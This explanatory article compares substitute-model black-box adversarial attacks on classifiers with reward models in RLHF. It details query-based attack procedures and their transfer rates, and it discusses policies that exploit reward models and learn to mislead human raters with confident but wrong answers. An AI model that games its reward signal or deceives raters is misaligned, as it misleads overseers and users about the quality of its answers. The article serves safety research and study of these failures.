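# Substitute models in black-box attacks and reward models in human feedback training

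## What a substitute model is, and why a reward model counts as one

A substitute model is a machine-learning model trained on another system's answers to imitate it, so that its maker can work on the imitation in place of the original. The term comes from computer security, where researchers showed in 2016 and 2017 that an attacker could fool image classifiers running on a company's servers without seeing their code or training data. The attacker trained a substitute on the classifier's answers, looked for inputs that fooled the substitute, and sent them to the original, which usually got them wrong too.

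Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, took shape in the same years as substitute-model attacks and has the same parts. People compare answers from a language model, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model, which serves as a copy of human judgement. Attack researchers measured how often an input that fools a substitute model also fools the original. If their findings hold when the original is a person, RLHF will tend to produce answers that look better to people than they are. Otherwise, most faults of a reward model will show up as answers that anyone can see are bad.

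### Classifiers, adversarial examples and transfer

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a malware detector labels a program "benign" or "malware", and a digit reader labels a picture of a handwritten digit with a number from 0 to 9. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) mostly attacked classifiers that were deep neural networks, which compute a probability for every class and return the most probable one as the label.

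An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it while a person notices nothing. Papernot and colleagues print two pictures of a stop sign that look the same to a human reader, and a neural network labels the second one a yield sign. Write $x$ for the original image, $\tilde{O}(x)$ for the label the classifier gives it, and $z$ for the change. The attacker looks for the smallest $z$ for which

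$$\tilde{O}(x+z) \neq \tilde{O}(x).$$

This attack is untargeted because any wrong label will do. A targeted attack needs a particular label, such as "yield". Keeping $z$ small hides the alteration and also ensures that the picture still shows a stop sign. If the classifier labeled the original picture correctly, any different label for the altered one must therefore be wrong, and nobody has to check it.

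How an attacker finds $z$ depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and uses them to compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would shift the class probabilities. The attacker then changes the pixels accordingly. In a black-box attack, the weights are secret. Papernot and colleagues allowed their attacker only to send inputs, called queries, and read back labels. The terms vary slightly between sources. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses "black box" only when the attacker has no more than general knowledge of the system and calls query access "gray box", while the attack papers count query access as black-box.

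An attacker who doesn't have the target model's weights can't compute its gradients, so the attacker trains a substitute model. To do this, the attacker queries the target to label a set of inputs, trains a network on the results, and computes gradients on that network, whose weights are known. The target is the system that supplies the labels and that the final input has to affect. The attack works only if an input that fools the substitute also fools the target, which researchers call transfer. The transfer rate is the share of inputs crafted on the substitute that have the intended effect on the target. Papernot and colleagues reported a rate of 84.24% against a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind.

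Fidelity is how often the substitute gives the same answer as the target on a stated set of inputs. It differs from accuracy, which is how often the substitute's answers are correct. A substitute that reproduces the target's mistakes has high fidelity but is wrong wherever the target is wrong. This is not a defect for an attacker. Papernot and colleagues designed their training procedure to trace the target's decision boundaries, where its label changes, rather than to make the substitute as accurate as possible.

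### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the primary reference for the modern method. In that paper, people chose between stretches of play by an agent in Atari games. The standard recipe for language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, on demonstrations written by hired labelers, so that it would answer a request instead of continuing it. The next three steps together resemble the black-box attack.

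Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, each with a winner and a loser. This step used about 33,000 prompts.

Developers then fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The raters never gave numbers, only preferences, so the fitting needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $p = e^{r}$, only the difference between the scores $r$ remains:

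$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers the first, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score from a reward model with weights $\theta$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any gap $d$ into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88%. Training looks for the weights that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the loss

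$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the answer that won, $y_l$ the answer that lost, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over $D$. A pair that the reward model puts in the right order with a gap of 1 adds about 0.31 to the loss before averaging; the same gap in the wrong order adds about 1.31. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so the scale has no natural zero, and a "high" score means high beside other answers to the same prompt.

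Ouyang and colleagues also give figures that amount to a measure of fidelity. They split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with one another. The target in RLHF is thus a group of people who disagree with one another more than a quarter of the time, whereas a hosted classifier normally returns the same label for the same picture.

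In the last step the developers optimise the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

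where $P$ is the collection of training prompts, $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer the policy might write to $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which the policy started. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from that starting model: the average, over answers the policy writes, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Suppose the starting model would have given a certain answer one time in a thousand and the policy now gives it every time. The divergence on that prompt is $\log 1000$, about 6.9, and the change pays only if it raises the expected score by more than $6.9\beta$.

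Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, the stage of training when the reward-model score still rises but the measure it stands in for falls. Over-optimisation was a risk because the roughly 31,000 prompts in this step had no human labels, which left the reward model's score as the only basis for rating answers in each round of training.

Not all training after the initial text-prediction stage works this way. Lambert lists RLHF alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Direct preference optimisation and the algorithms that followed it adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The analogy with substitute attacks holds best when a developer trains a separate reward model and then optimises the policy against it.

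### The two procedures side by side

| | Black-box attack | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A remote classifier | Human raters |
| Label | The class that the classifier returns for one input | The rater's choice of the better of two answers |
| Substitute | A network trained on those classes | The reward model |
| Optimiser | Gradient steps on a single input | Reinforcement learning on the policy's weights |
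| Limit on change | The smallest alteration that works, so that people notice nothing | A KL penalty on distance from the starting model |
| Success | The target returns a wrong label | The policy gives good answers, though training tracks only the reward-model score |

A reward model meets both parts of the definition because it learns from the target's labels, and something then optimises against it in the target's place. The reasons for limiting queries are also similar. An attacker wants to make few queries because many are easy to detect and covering every possible input is infeasible, while a developer wants few because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect.

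The rows for the optimiser and for the limit on change match less well. An attacker alters one picture at a time, whereas RLHF changes the policy's habits, so whatever earns a high score on the training prompts is likely to turn up in answers to other prompts too. The attacker's limit keeps the picture close enough to the original that the right label stays the same, so any new label on an almost unchanged stop sign is an error. The KL penalty restrains how far the policy drifts from its earlier behaviour, whether the drift is for better or worse. It has to allow for better answers because RLHF is meant to improve the policy, so a higher score for a new answer may be fully deserved.

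People also have different roles in the two cases. In the attack on a classifier, human judgment is the standard of correctness, so a sign is a stop sign if people see it as one. In RLHF, the human is the target, and the standard has to come from somewhere else.

### Three measures, three kinds of high score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provide that separate standard by distinguishing three rewards for the same answer. True quality, $R^*$, is how good the answer is, for example whether a program does what the task requires. Establishing it typically takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. Rater approval, $R^{\text{human}}$, is how good a person says the answer is, typically while working alone and with limited time. The reward-model score, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the number the policy trains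 on.

A reward model's score can differ from an answer's quality for two reasons. First, raters take shortcuts. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when these are assertive, sycophantic (flattering, or in agreement with the user) or verbose. The reward model learns these errors too, because the raters' approvals are all it has to learn from. Second, the reward model has seen a limited set of comparisons and generalises imperfectly from them, so its score can differ from what raters would approve. An answer with a high score can therefore be a good one that raters would approve, a flawed one that they would approve, or one that they would not approve.

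A higher score from the reward model can reflect a real improvement in quality that raters also approve of. In an example from Lambert, a base model was asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, followed by rambling text about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A model after RLHF and related training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. The second answer is better, raters would presumably agree, and a reward model that scores it higher is working as intended.

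Some answers are shared exploits, meaning that the reward model and the raters both overrate them. Suppose a rater compares two answers to a question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One is confident and neatly laid out but wrongly gives two weeks, while the other is hesitant but correct. The rater, who has many more comparisons to get through, picks the confident answer without looking it up. A reward model trained on many such choices learns to give higher scores to confident, tidy answers.

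It can also be a substitute-only exploit, which the reward model overrates but raters do not. No attentive rater would choose the rice answer with a string of random words in the middle. Yet Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found that leading reward models gave high scores to answers with random text in the middle and to answers with no punctuation. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs to state-of-the-art reward models in ways that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking. The models' performance dropped substantially, which suggests that their scores depend partly on something other than quality.

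Real answers mix the three. A long reply may hold more information than a short one and also more padding, and part of its extra score is then earned. The distinction still matters for counting. Bukharin and colleagues call an attack on a reward model successful when it yields two answers to one prompt such that

$$R_\theta(x,y_1) > R_\theta(x,y_2) \quad\text{while}\quad R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) < R_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2),$$

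with $R_\theta$ the score from the reward model under attack and $R_{\text{gold}}$ a stand-in for human values. In a simulation the stand-in is a gold reward model, a second reward model that plays the rater, so that the target's verdict on every answer is known. Outside simulation it is a language model or a human judge. If it is a human judge, this test catches substitute-only exploits and misses shared ones, because a judge whom the worse answer takes in will rank it first, just as the reward model did.

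### What the attacker wants and what the developer wants

An attacker wants the target to err, whereas a chatbot developer wants a good policy and gains nothing from a rater's mistake. A shared exploit would therefore be a complete success for an attacker but is a failure for the developer. It still scores well under the training objective, which credits the policy with the reward-model score regardless of which of the three kinds of answer earned it.

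This can happen without anyone intending it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) classes such outcomes as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. Wen and colleagues call the effect U-Sophistry, with the U standing for "unintended". *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* uses the language of attacks to explain that in RLHF the policy is trained partly to exploit the reward model, and the "adversary" may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the routine procedure that adjusts a network's weights. It adds that the policy may instead learn to trick the human.

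How easily that happens depends on how well exploits transfer from the reward model to human raters. Wen and colleagues argue that fooling raters is both harder and worse than fooling the reward model alone. It is harder because the policy trains on $R^{\text{train}}$ and never observes $R^{\text{human}}$, so an exploit has to generalise beyond the reward model. It is worse because people can reject an answer they recognise as bad, and a shared exploit keeps them from recognising it. Their experiments are more open to doubt than their definitions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the reported effect to bugs in the training setup, though in the blog post that sets out their review they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

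The difference in aim also changes how the result can be checked. An attacker sends the altered picture to the target and can tell immediately from the label whether the attack worked. A developer who checks the policy by asking raters learns whether it is exploiting faults that only the reward model has. If the raters' approval has risen along with the reward model's score, the policy may have improved, or it may have found an exploit that works on both. Only a measure of true quality that does not depend on those raters can distinguish the two.

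## Which inputs are sent to the target for labels

A substitute model learns about its target only from the inputs the target has labeled, and it must extrapolate to all others. The researchers who attacked classifiers chose those inputs by a rule designed to produce a usable copy from few queries. In RLHF, the developer chooses which answers raters compare, and can later send them answers written by the trained policy. Those later labels can correct an exploit, but only if raters see it and dislike it.

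### The attacker's training procedure

An attacker can't query the target for the label of every possible input, because there are too many. A picture with $M$ pixels, each taking one of $K$ values, has $K^M$ versions, so even a 28-by-28 black-and-white picture has $2^{784}$, or about $10^{236}$. Papernot and colleagues tried sending the target random Gaussian noise, but their substitutes failed to learn from the labels. They suspect that noise is too unlike the inputs that the target normally handles. A digit classifier assigns a digit even to a picture of static, but that label gives little information about where the classifier separates 3s from 8s.

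The procedure that worked starts from a small set $S_0$ of realistic inputs, for example ten pictures of each digit, and a type of network that suits the task. The attacker then repeats three steps:

1. Send every new picture to the target and record the label.
2. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labeled pictures.
3. Make one new picture from each picture in the set, and add the new ones to the set.

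The new pictures come from a formula that Papernot and colleagues call Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

$$S_{\rho+1}=\big\{x+\lambda\cdot\operatorname{sgn}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\big) : x\in S_\rho\big\}\cup S_\rho .$$

Here $\rho$ counts the rounds and $F$ is the substitute. Its Jacobian $J_F(x)$ is a table of derivatives showing how each class probability would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker takes the row for $\tilde{O}(x)$, the label that the target gave, keeps only the sign of each entry, and shifts every pixel by $\lambda$ in that direction. Papernot and colleagues mostly used $\lambda=0.1$, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Suppose the target labeled a picture 7 and one of its pixels has brightness 0.4. The pixel goes to 0.5 if brightening it would raise the substitute's probability for 7, and to 0.3 if brightening it would lower that probability.

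The idea is that the substitute needs more examples in the directions where the output changes. Only the substitute needs derivatives, so the target can be a model without any, such as a decision tree. The step size, $\lambda$, affected the attack more than the substitute's accuracy. In a test on a locally trained target, changing the step size changed the accuracy by no more than 3%. But when Papernot and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the transfer rate fell from 22.35% to 10.82% for a smaller alteration and from 85.22% to 82.07% for a larger one.

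Each round doubles the set, so $n$ starting pictures require $n\cdot 2^{\rho}$ queries. A hundred pictures become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. After the first $\sigma$ rounds the attacker draws only $\kappa$ pictures per round and makes new ones from those, which brings the total down to

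$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma}+\kappa\,(\rho-\sigma).$$

With $n=100$, $\sigma=3$ and $\kappa=400$, ten rounds take $800+2{,}800=3{,}600$ queries.

The same paper also describes reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels past the limits of black and white. Against a neural-network target, the original procedure produced a substitute that matched 78.01% of the target's labels on test digits. Reversing the sign raised this to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered it to 82.90%, which was still higher than the original, and used about one twenty-eighth of the original's queries.

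### The attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

For the test on MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. MetaMind's service automatically trained a network on them and then returned only labels. The network classified 94.97% of validation digits correctly.

An attacker who had none of the target's training data did nearly as well starting from digits written on a trackpad as from pictures in the standard MNIST collection. In one attack, the researchers started with 100 digits they had written on a laptop trackpad. Six rounds, each of which doubled the set, brought it to 6,400 labeled pictures and raised the substitute's accuracy from 18.70% to 67.00%. They then altered the 10,000 MNIST test pictures to fool the substitute, and MetaMind's network misread 78.72% of them. A second attack started with 150 pictures from the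 MNIST test set, which six doublings would bring to 9,600. This substitute reached 81.20% accuracy, and MetaMind's network misread 84.24% of the pictures altered to fool it. Both rates include the roughly 5% of digits that the network would have misread anyway.

The researchers again uploaded MNIST, this time to Amazon and Google, and attacked the resulting models. They tried both a neural network and logistic regression as substitutes. Logistic regression is a much simpler model that computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixels. The table shows the share of altered pictures that each target misclassified.

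| Queries | Amazon, neural-network substitute | Amazon, logistic-regression substitute | Google, neural-network substitute | Google, logistic-regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with sign reversal and reservoir sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The best-known misclassification rates, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, required only 800 queries each. Amazon's documentation showed that its service used logistic regression, as the substitute did, which Papernot and colleagues give as the reason the attack went so well. More queries did not always help. The logistic-regression substitute for Google's model did better with 2,000 queries chosen by the refined rule than with 6,400 chosen by the original one.

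All of these targets classified small grey pictures of the ten digits, and the researchers had set them up for the tests. Larger inputs need more queries. For a test on traffic signs, with 43 classes and 3,072 numbers per picture compared with 784 for the digits, Papernot and colleagues started from 500 or 1,000 pictures, and between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs fooled the target. Doubling a set of 1,000 pictures six times brings the total to 64,000 queries. Written answers vary in far more ways than traffic signs do, and a person takes much longer to give a label than a hosted classifier does.

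### Who chooses the answers that raters compare

The first round of RLHF has no equivalent of the Jacobian step, because the developer collects comparisons before the reward model exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 manual whose figures are rules of thumb without sources, recommends generating four to eight answers to each of 50,000 to 100,000 prompts. It suggests using several models and several temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is), because raters' choices between near-identical answers are uninformative. Three people then judge each pair, at $2 to $5 per comparison, for a final set of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. At these prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $200,000.

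Users can also do the judging. *Users as Annotators* (2025) covers chat products in which a user sees two answers and chooses the better one. The answers may come from two versions of one model family or from two checkpoints (saved stages) of the same training run. The user supplies the prompt and the judgment, but the developer decides which models produce the answers.

The manual also recommends discarding any pair on which fewer than 70% of annotators agree. With three annotators, this leaves only the unanimous pairs, since two out of three is 67%. The filter makes sense if a split vote is mostly noise, but it also removes the closely matched pairs from which a reward model could learn where people's preferences change. Papernot and colleagues, by contrast, wanted inputs near the target's decision boundaries.

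Some developers do select close calls, but from pairs that are already labeled. *RightDiff* (2026) assembled about 109,000 pairs from four public sources and trained a reward model on 50,000 of them. It then selected 5,000 "boundary" pairs for the reinforcement-learning stage, which the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. This resembles the attacker's search for informative inputs, except that raters received no new pairs to label.

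Public datasets vary widely in size. Among the sources in *RightDiff* whose names include a size, the largest is Skywork Reward Preference 80K, with about 80,000 pairs filtered partly by rules and partly by people. *ResponseRank* (2025) used 9,846 comparisons from MultiPref after removing long texts. Specialised sets are smaller. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), on how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, collected 972 judgments and kept 821, from 87 participants. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for legal questions, has 1,331 pairs.

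The bigger sets hold many more labels than the 800 that were enough against Amazon, but each label carries less information. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, whereas a choice among ten digits can carry about 3.3 bits.

Other developers don't ask raters for any labels. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) optimises a new policy against an open reward model that others had built. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but the policy never trains on that dataset's human choices. No rater judges this policy's answers during training, so an exploit that any rater would reject can keep its high score. The recipe does reduce the score of answers that run too long, which guards against one familiar fault.

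### A target that disagrees with itself

Two raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, and more recent figures are somewhat higher. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, above the 60–75% range the paper uses for comparison. *LegalRewardBench* also found about 80% agreement when people rechecked 5% of its pairs without seeing the earlier verdicts. Its annotators worked from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, which probably raised agreement.

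Some of the disagreement comes from people changing their own answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The estimate is rough because there were only 75 comparisons, and the task was unusual, but differences in taste between people cannot explain this result.

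One can still define a single target for the reward model to copy. *Users as Annotators* treats the probability in the Bradley–Terry model as the share of the whole population that would prefer the first answer. If that share is $p$, two people drawn at random agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2 .$$

If every pair is equally contested, an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that about 84% of raters side with the majority on each pair ($p\approx 0.84$). A reward model that always chose the majority's answer would then match an individual rater 84% of the time, the highest rate any model could reach. But the same agreement rate could also arise if raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, which would lower the ceiling to about 73%. The InstructGPT reward models matched labelers roughly 70 to 72% of the time, so they may have been close to the ceiling or more than ten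 points below it.

A single vote is a poor estimate of a population's preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained on vote shares, and because most comparisons in one of its datasets had a single labeler, it kept only the pairs with two or more. Single votes are least reliable near the decision boundary, where people are almost evenly split. Suppose 55% of people prefer the first of two answers. One vote matches the majority's choice 55% of the time, the majority of three votes matches it 57% of the time, and it takes about 270 votes to get it right 95% of the time. An attacker can locate a fixed classifier's boundary with one query on either side, but querying human raters near the boundary uses the most labels where each one is least reliable, which is a fair argument for the filter that discards split votes.

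Disagreement between raters is useful for setting the reward model's scale. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the majority determines the gap between two scores. If raters never disagreed, wider gaps would always lower the training loss, so the labels would determine the order of the answers but not the distances between their scores. Dropping ties loses some of this information. In the MultiPref data, 26.32% of annotations are ties, and *ResponseRank* excludes them from both training and testing because the standard loss doesn't account for ties.

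Whether an answer is a shared exploit also depends on which raters see it. *Users as Annotators* distinguishes attentive users, who tend to prefer the stronger model's answers, from casual ones, who may choose either with equal probability. An answer with a well-hidden error may fool most casual readers but few specialists. The rate of transfer to human raters therefore depends on the people as well as the answers, and it changes when the developer hires different people.

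### Labeling what the policy writes

Optimisation soon moves the policy away from the answers that raters compared. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe the usual remedy, which is to repeat the whole cycle. In round $k$ the developer takes the policy $\pi_{k-1}$ from the previous round, has it write two answers to each of a set of prompts, and sends the pairs to the raters. If the developer keeps the old comparisons too, the training set grows as

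$$D_k = D_{k-1}\cup\big\{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,\text{label}) : y_0,y_1\sim\pi_{k-1}(\cdot\mid x)\big\}.$$

The developer then trains a new reward model on $D_k$ and optimises the policy against it.

This resembles the attacker's augmentation formula quite closely. In both procedures, the current substitute helps determine the next queries, and the new inputs lie in the direction that increases its output. The attacker's step with a positive $\lambda$ makes the substitute more confident of the target's label, and reinforcement learning raises the reward model's score. Both procedures then retrain the substitute on the old and new labels together.

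The attacker's new inputs stay closer to the earlier ones than the developer's do. The attacker shifts each pixel by a tenth of the brightness scale and asks the target for a new label, to map the target's boundaries before crafting any adversarial pictures. The developer optimises the policy for thousands of steps before asking human raters to judge its outputs, so those outputs already include any exploits the policy has found. An attacker would do the equivalent by sending finished adversarial pictures to the target and retraining the substitute on the labels. Pictures that failed to fool the target would correct the substitute, but those that fooled it would get wrong labels and teach the substitute the target's mistakes.

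A developer can also choose which of the policy's outputs to have labelled. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a baseline adapted from the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, in which people compare stretches of an agent's behaviour. The baseline trains an ensemble of reward models with different random starting weights. Each round, it samples up to 200 stretches of behaviour from the current policy, adds others from a safe reference policy, forms all possible pairs, and requests labels for the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions vary most. This is closer to the Jacobian step than plain sampling is, because the substitutes' uncertainty determines the queries. However, if every model in the ensemble overrates the same behaviour, the variance is low and pairs containing it may never reach a rater.

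### A simulation of four rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested how well repeated labeling limits over-optimization. They used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating RLHF, and replaced the raters with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters. The reward models they tested had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. In each round, the gold model supplied preferences on 1,000 instructions, and the policy was then trained for 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds, and scored the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions.

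After one round, the policy over-optimised so badly that its gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive even beyond that point with every tested method of combining the data. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, particularly at divergences between 50 and 200. Some of this advantage must come from the amount of data, since a pooled set has four times as many labels by the last round. Wolf and colleagues connect the advantage with earlier evidence that larger training sets reduce over-optimisation. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, so labels on the policy's recent answers were more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's answers.

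The gains levelled off after three rounds, and every design still showed a little over-optimisation after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the two reward models, not just the averages. In every round, the distributions first converged and then moved apart again as the policy went further from its starting point. New labels had improved the reward model much more near the answers in its training set than far from them.

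The results also depended on where each new round started. The most reliable design discarded the trained policy and restarted from the original model each round, using the improved reward model. When the researchers instead continued from the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. They attribute this to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to find better ones. Starting each round partway between the original model's weights and the latest policy's gave steady improvement, but could not correct the runs that had over-optimised most.

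These models are tiny by 2026 standards, and larger reward models did better in the same experiment. The direction of the results is more informative than the number of rounds.

### Does the reward model need to be robust?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk that a policy will exploit its reward model as high, because the policy has a strong incentive to do so and at least moderate ability. One objection in the online discussion of the essay was that this matters less if raters keep supplying fresh labels. The reward model then has to be right, on average, about the answers the current policy writes, rather than withstand every conceivable attack. When the policy exploits a fault, the faulty answers appear in the next batch, the raters reject them, and the retrained reward model stops rewarding them. On this view, the developer of a fragile reward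 model needs extra labels, and the KL penalty limits the damage between batches.

The reply accepted the mechanism but questioned how many labels it would need. If the reward model generalises well from each correction, the number may grow in line with the difficulty of the task. If raters have to reject most exploits one by one, it may grow exponentially. In that case, the developer might as well drop the reward model and train the policy directly on human verdicts. Adversarial training, in which developers deliberately search for a model's failures and train on them, has made models more robust, but they can still be attacked. RLHF does the same thing less systematically. The shortage of labels could also worsen when developers want a policy to outperform people, because that takes much more optimisation than bringing out a skill the model already has.

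In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, a thousand labels per round prevented the collapse, which is consistent with the objection. But some over-optimisation remained and gains were smaller in later rounds, which suggests that the last faults take many labels to remove.

The two sides also disagreed about how much harm a temporary exploit does. One side saw a fault that raters can notice as an ordinary product defect, which a company has every reason to fix. The other side worried that once training has rewarded bad behaviour, later corrections might teach the policy to hide it. One proposed safeguard was to train a policy, collect labels on its answers, return to the last checkpoint, and train again with the corrected reward model, repeating the cycle until people approve of the result. Wolf and colleagues' most reliable design is a simple version of this that returns to the original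 model every time. Their failed attempts at recovery also support returning to an earlier checkpoint, though those failures involved uniform answers and no sign of concealment.

The objection explicitly assumes that the policy cannot fool the raters. Without that assumption, fresh labels may confirm an exploit.

### What fresh labels can correct

If one puts the three measures of an answer on a common scale, the reward model's error splits into two parts:

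$$R^{\text{train}}-R^{*}=\big(R^{\text{train}}-R^{\text{human}}\big)+\big(R^{\text{human}}-R^{*}\big).$$

The first bracket is how far the reward model differs from the raters, and the second is the raters' own error. A new label is a noisy measurement of $R^{\text{human}}$, so more labels can shrink the first bracket but don't affect the second unless the developer also changes who the raters are or how they work. Relabeling should therefore remove substitute-only exploits, which come from the first bracket, but leave shared exploits, which come from the second.

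For substitute-only exploits, this holds only if raters come across the exploit. If it appears in one answer in a thousand, a batch of 1,000 pairs (2,000 answers) has about a 14% chance of not containing it. Optimisation helps raters find it, because an exploit that earns a high score becomes more common.

A feature can also become too common for comparisons to teach the reward model much about it. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the difference between two scores, so a comparison teaches the model about a feature only if one answer has it and the other does not. Suppose the policy pads 95% of its answers with empty phrases. If both answers in each pair come from that policy, only 9.5% of pairs set a padded answer against an unpadded one. In the other pairs the padding largely cancels out, so the labels barely reflect the raters' dislike of it. Pairing the policy's answers with those of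 an older or different model avoids this, which is a reason to mix sources, as the baseline in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* did.

Labeling the policy's new answers reinforces shared exploits, which get high scores from both the reward model and the raters. One example is a confident, tidy and wrong answer about how long cooked rice keeps. If the policy writes more answers like it and raters prefer them, each new batch of labels further trains the reward model to score confidence and tidiness highly. A reward model that had only slightly overrated such answers will come to overrate them as much as the raters do.

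Wolf and colleagues apply the concept of performative stability, from the theory of performative prediction. A reward model is performatively stable if optimising a policy against it, labeling that policy's answers and retraining gives back the same reward model. Repeated rounds converge on such a point if the loss is well behaved and small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition, so convergence is not guaranteed. Even when the rounds do converge, stability requires only that the reward model match the raters' judgments of the answers the policy writes, so a reward model that reproduces all the raters' mistakes is also stable.

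The simulation cannot show this because its gold reward model both supplies the labels and measures success, so an answer that fools the gold model counts as good. The simulation does support the claim that relabeling reduces exploits that work only on the substitute. Testing the claim about exploits that also work on the target would require human raters, several rounds, and a measure of quality that does not depend on those raters.

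Relabeling could also change the mix of exploits that remain. Suppose a policy has 80 substitute-only exploits and 20 shared ones, and each round of labels removes three quarters of the substitute-only kind. After two rounds, 5 substitute-only exploits and 20 shared ones remain, so the shared portion has risen from a fifth to four fifths. The policy has fewer faults than before, but a developer who checks it by asking the same raters will find only the 5 substitute-only exploits, because the shared ones also fool the raters.

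## Whether a more faithful substitute gives more transfer

An attacker who makes more queries, or a developer who pays for more labels, can usually train a closer copy of the target. When researchers measure closeness on ordinary inputs, it is only loosely related to how many crafted inputs transfer or, in RLHF, to how good the trained policy is, because the inputs that matter are the ones an optimiser has produced. A closer copy should still help somewhat, since it should share more of the target's weaknesses, and a reward model that predicts raters' choices better should train a better policy.

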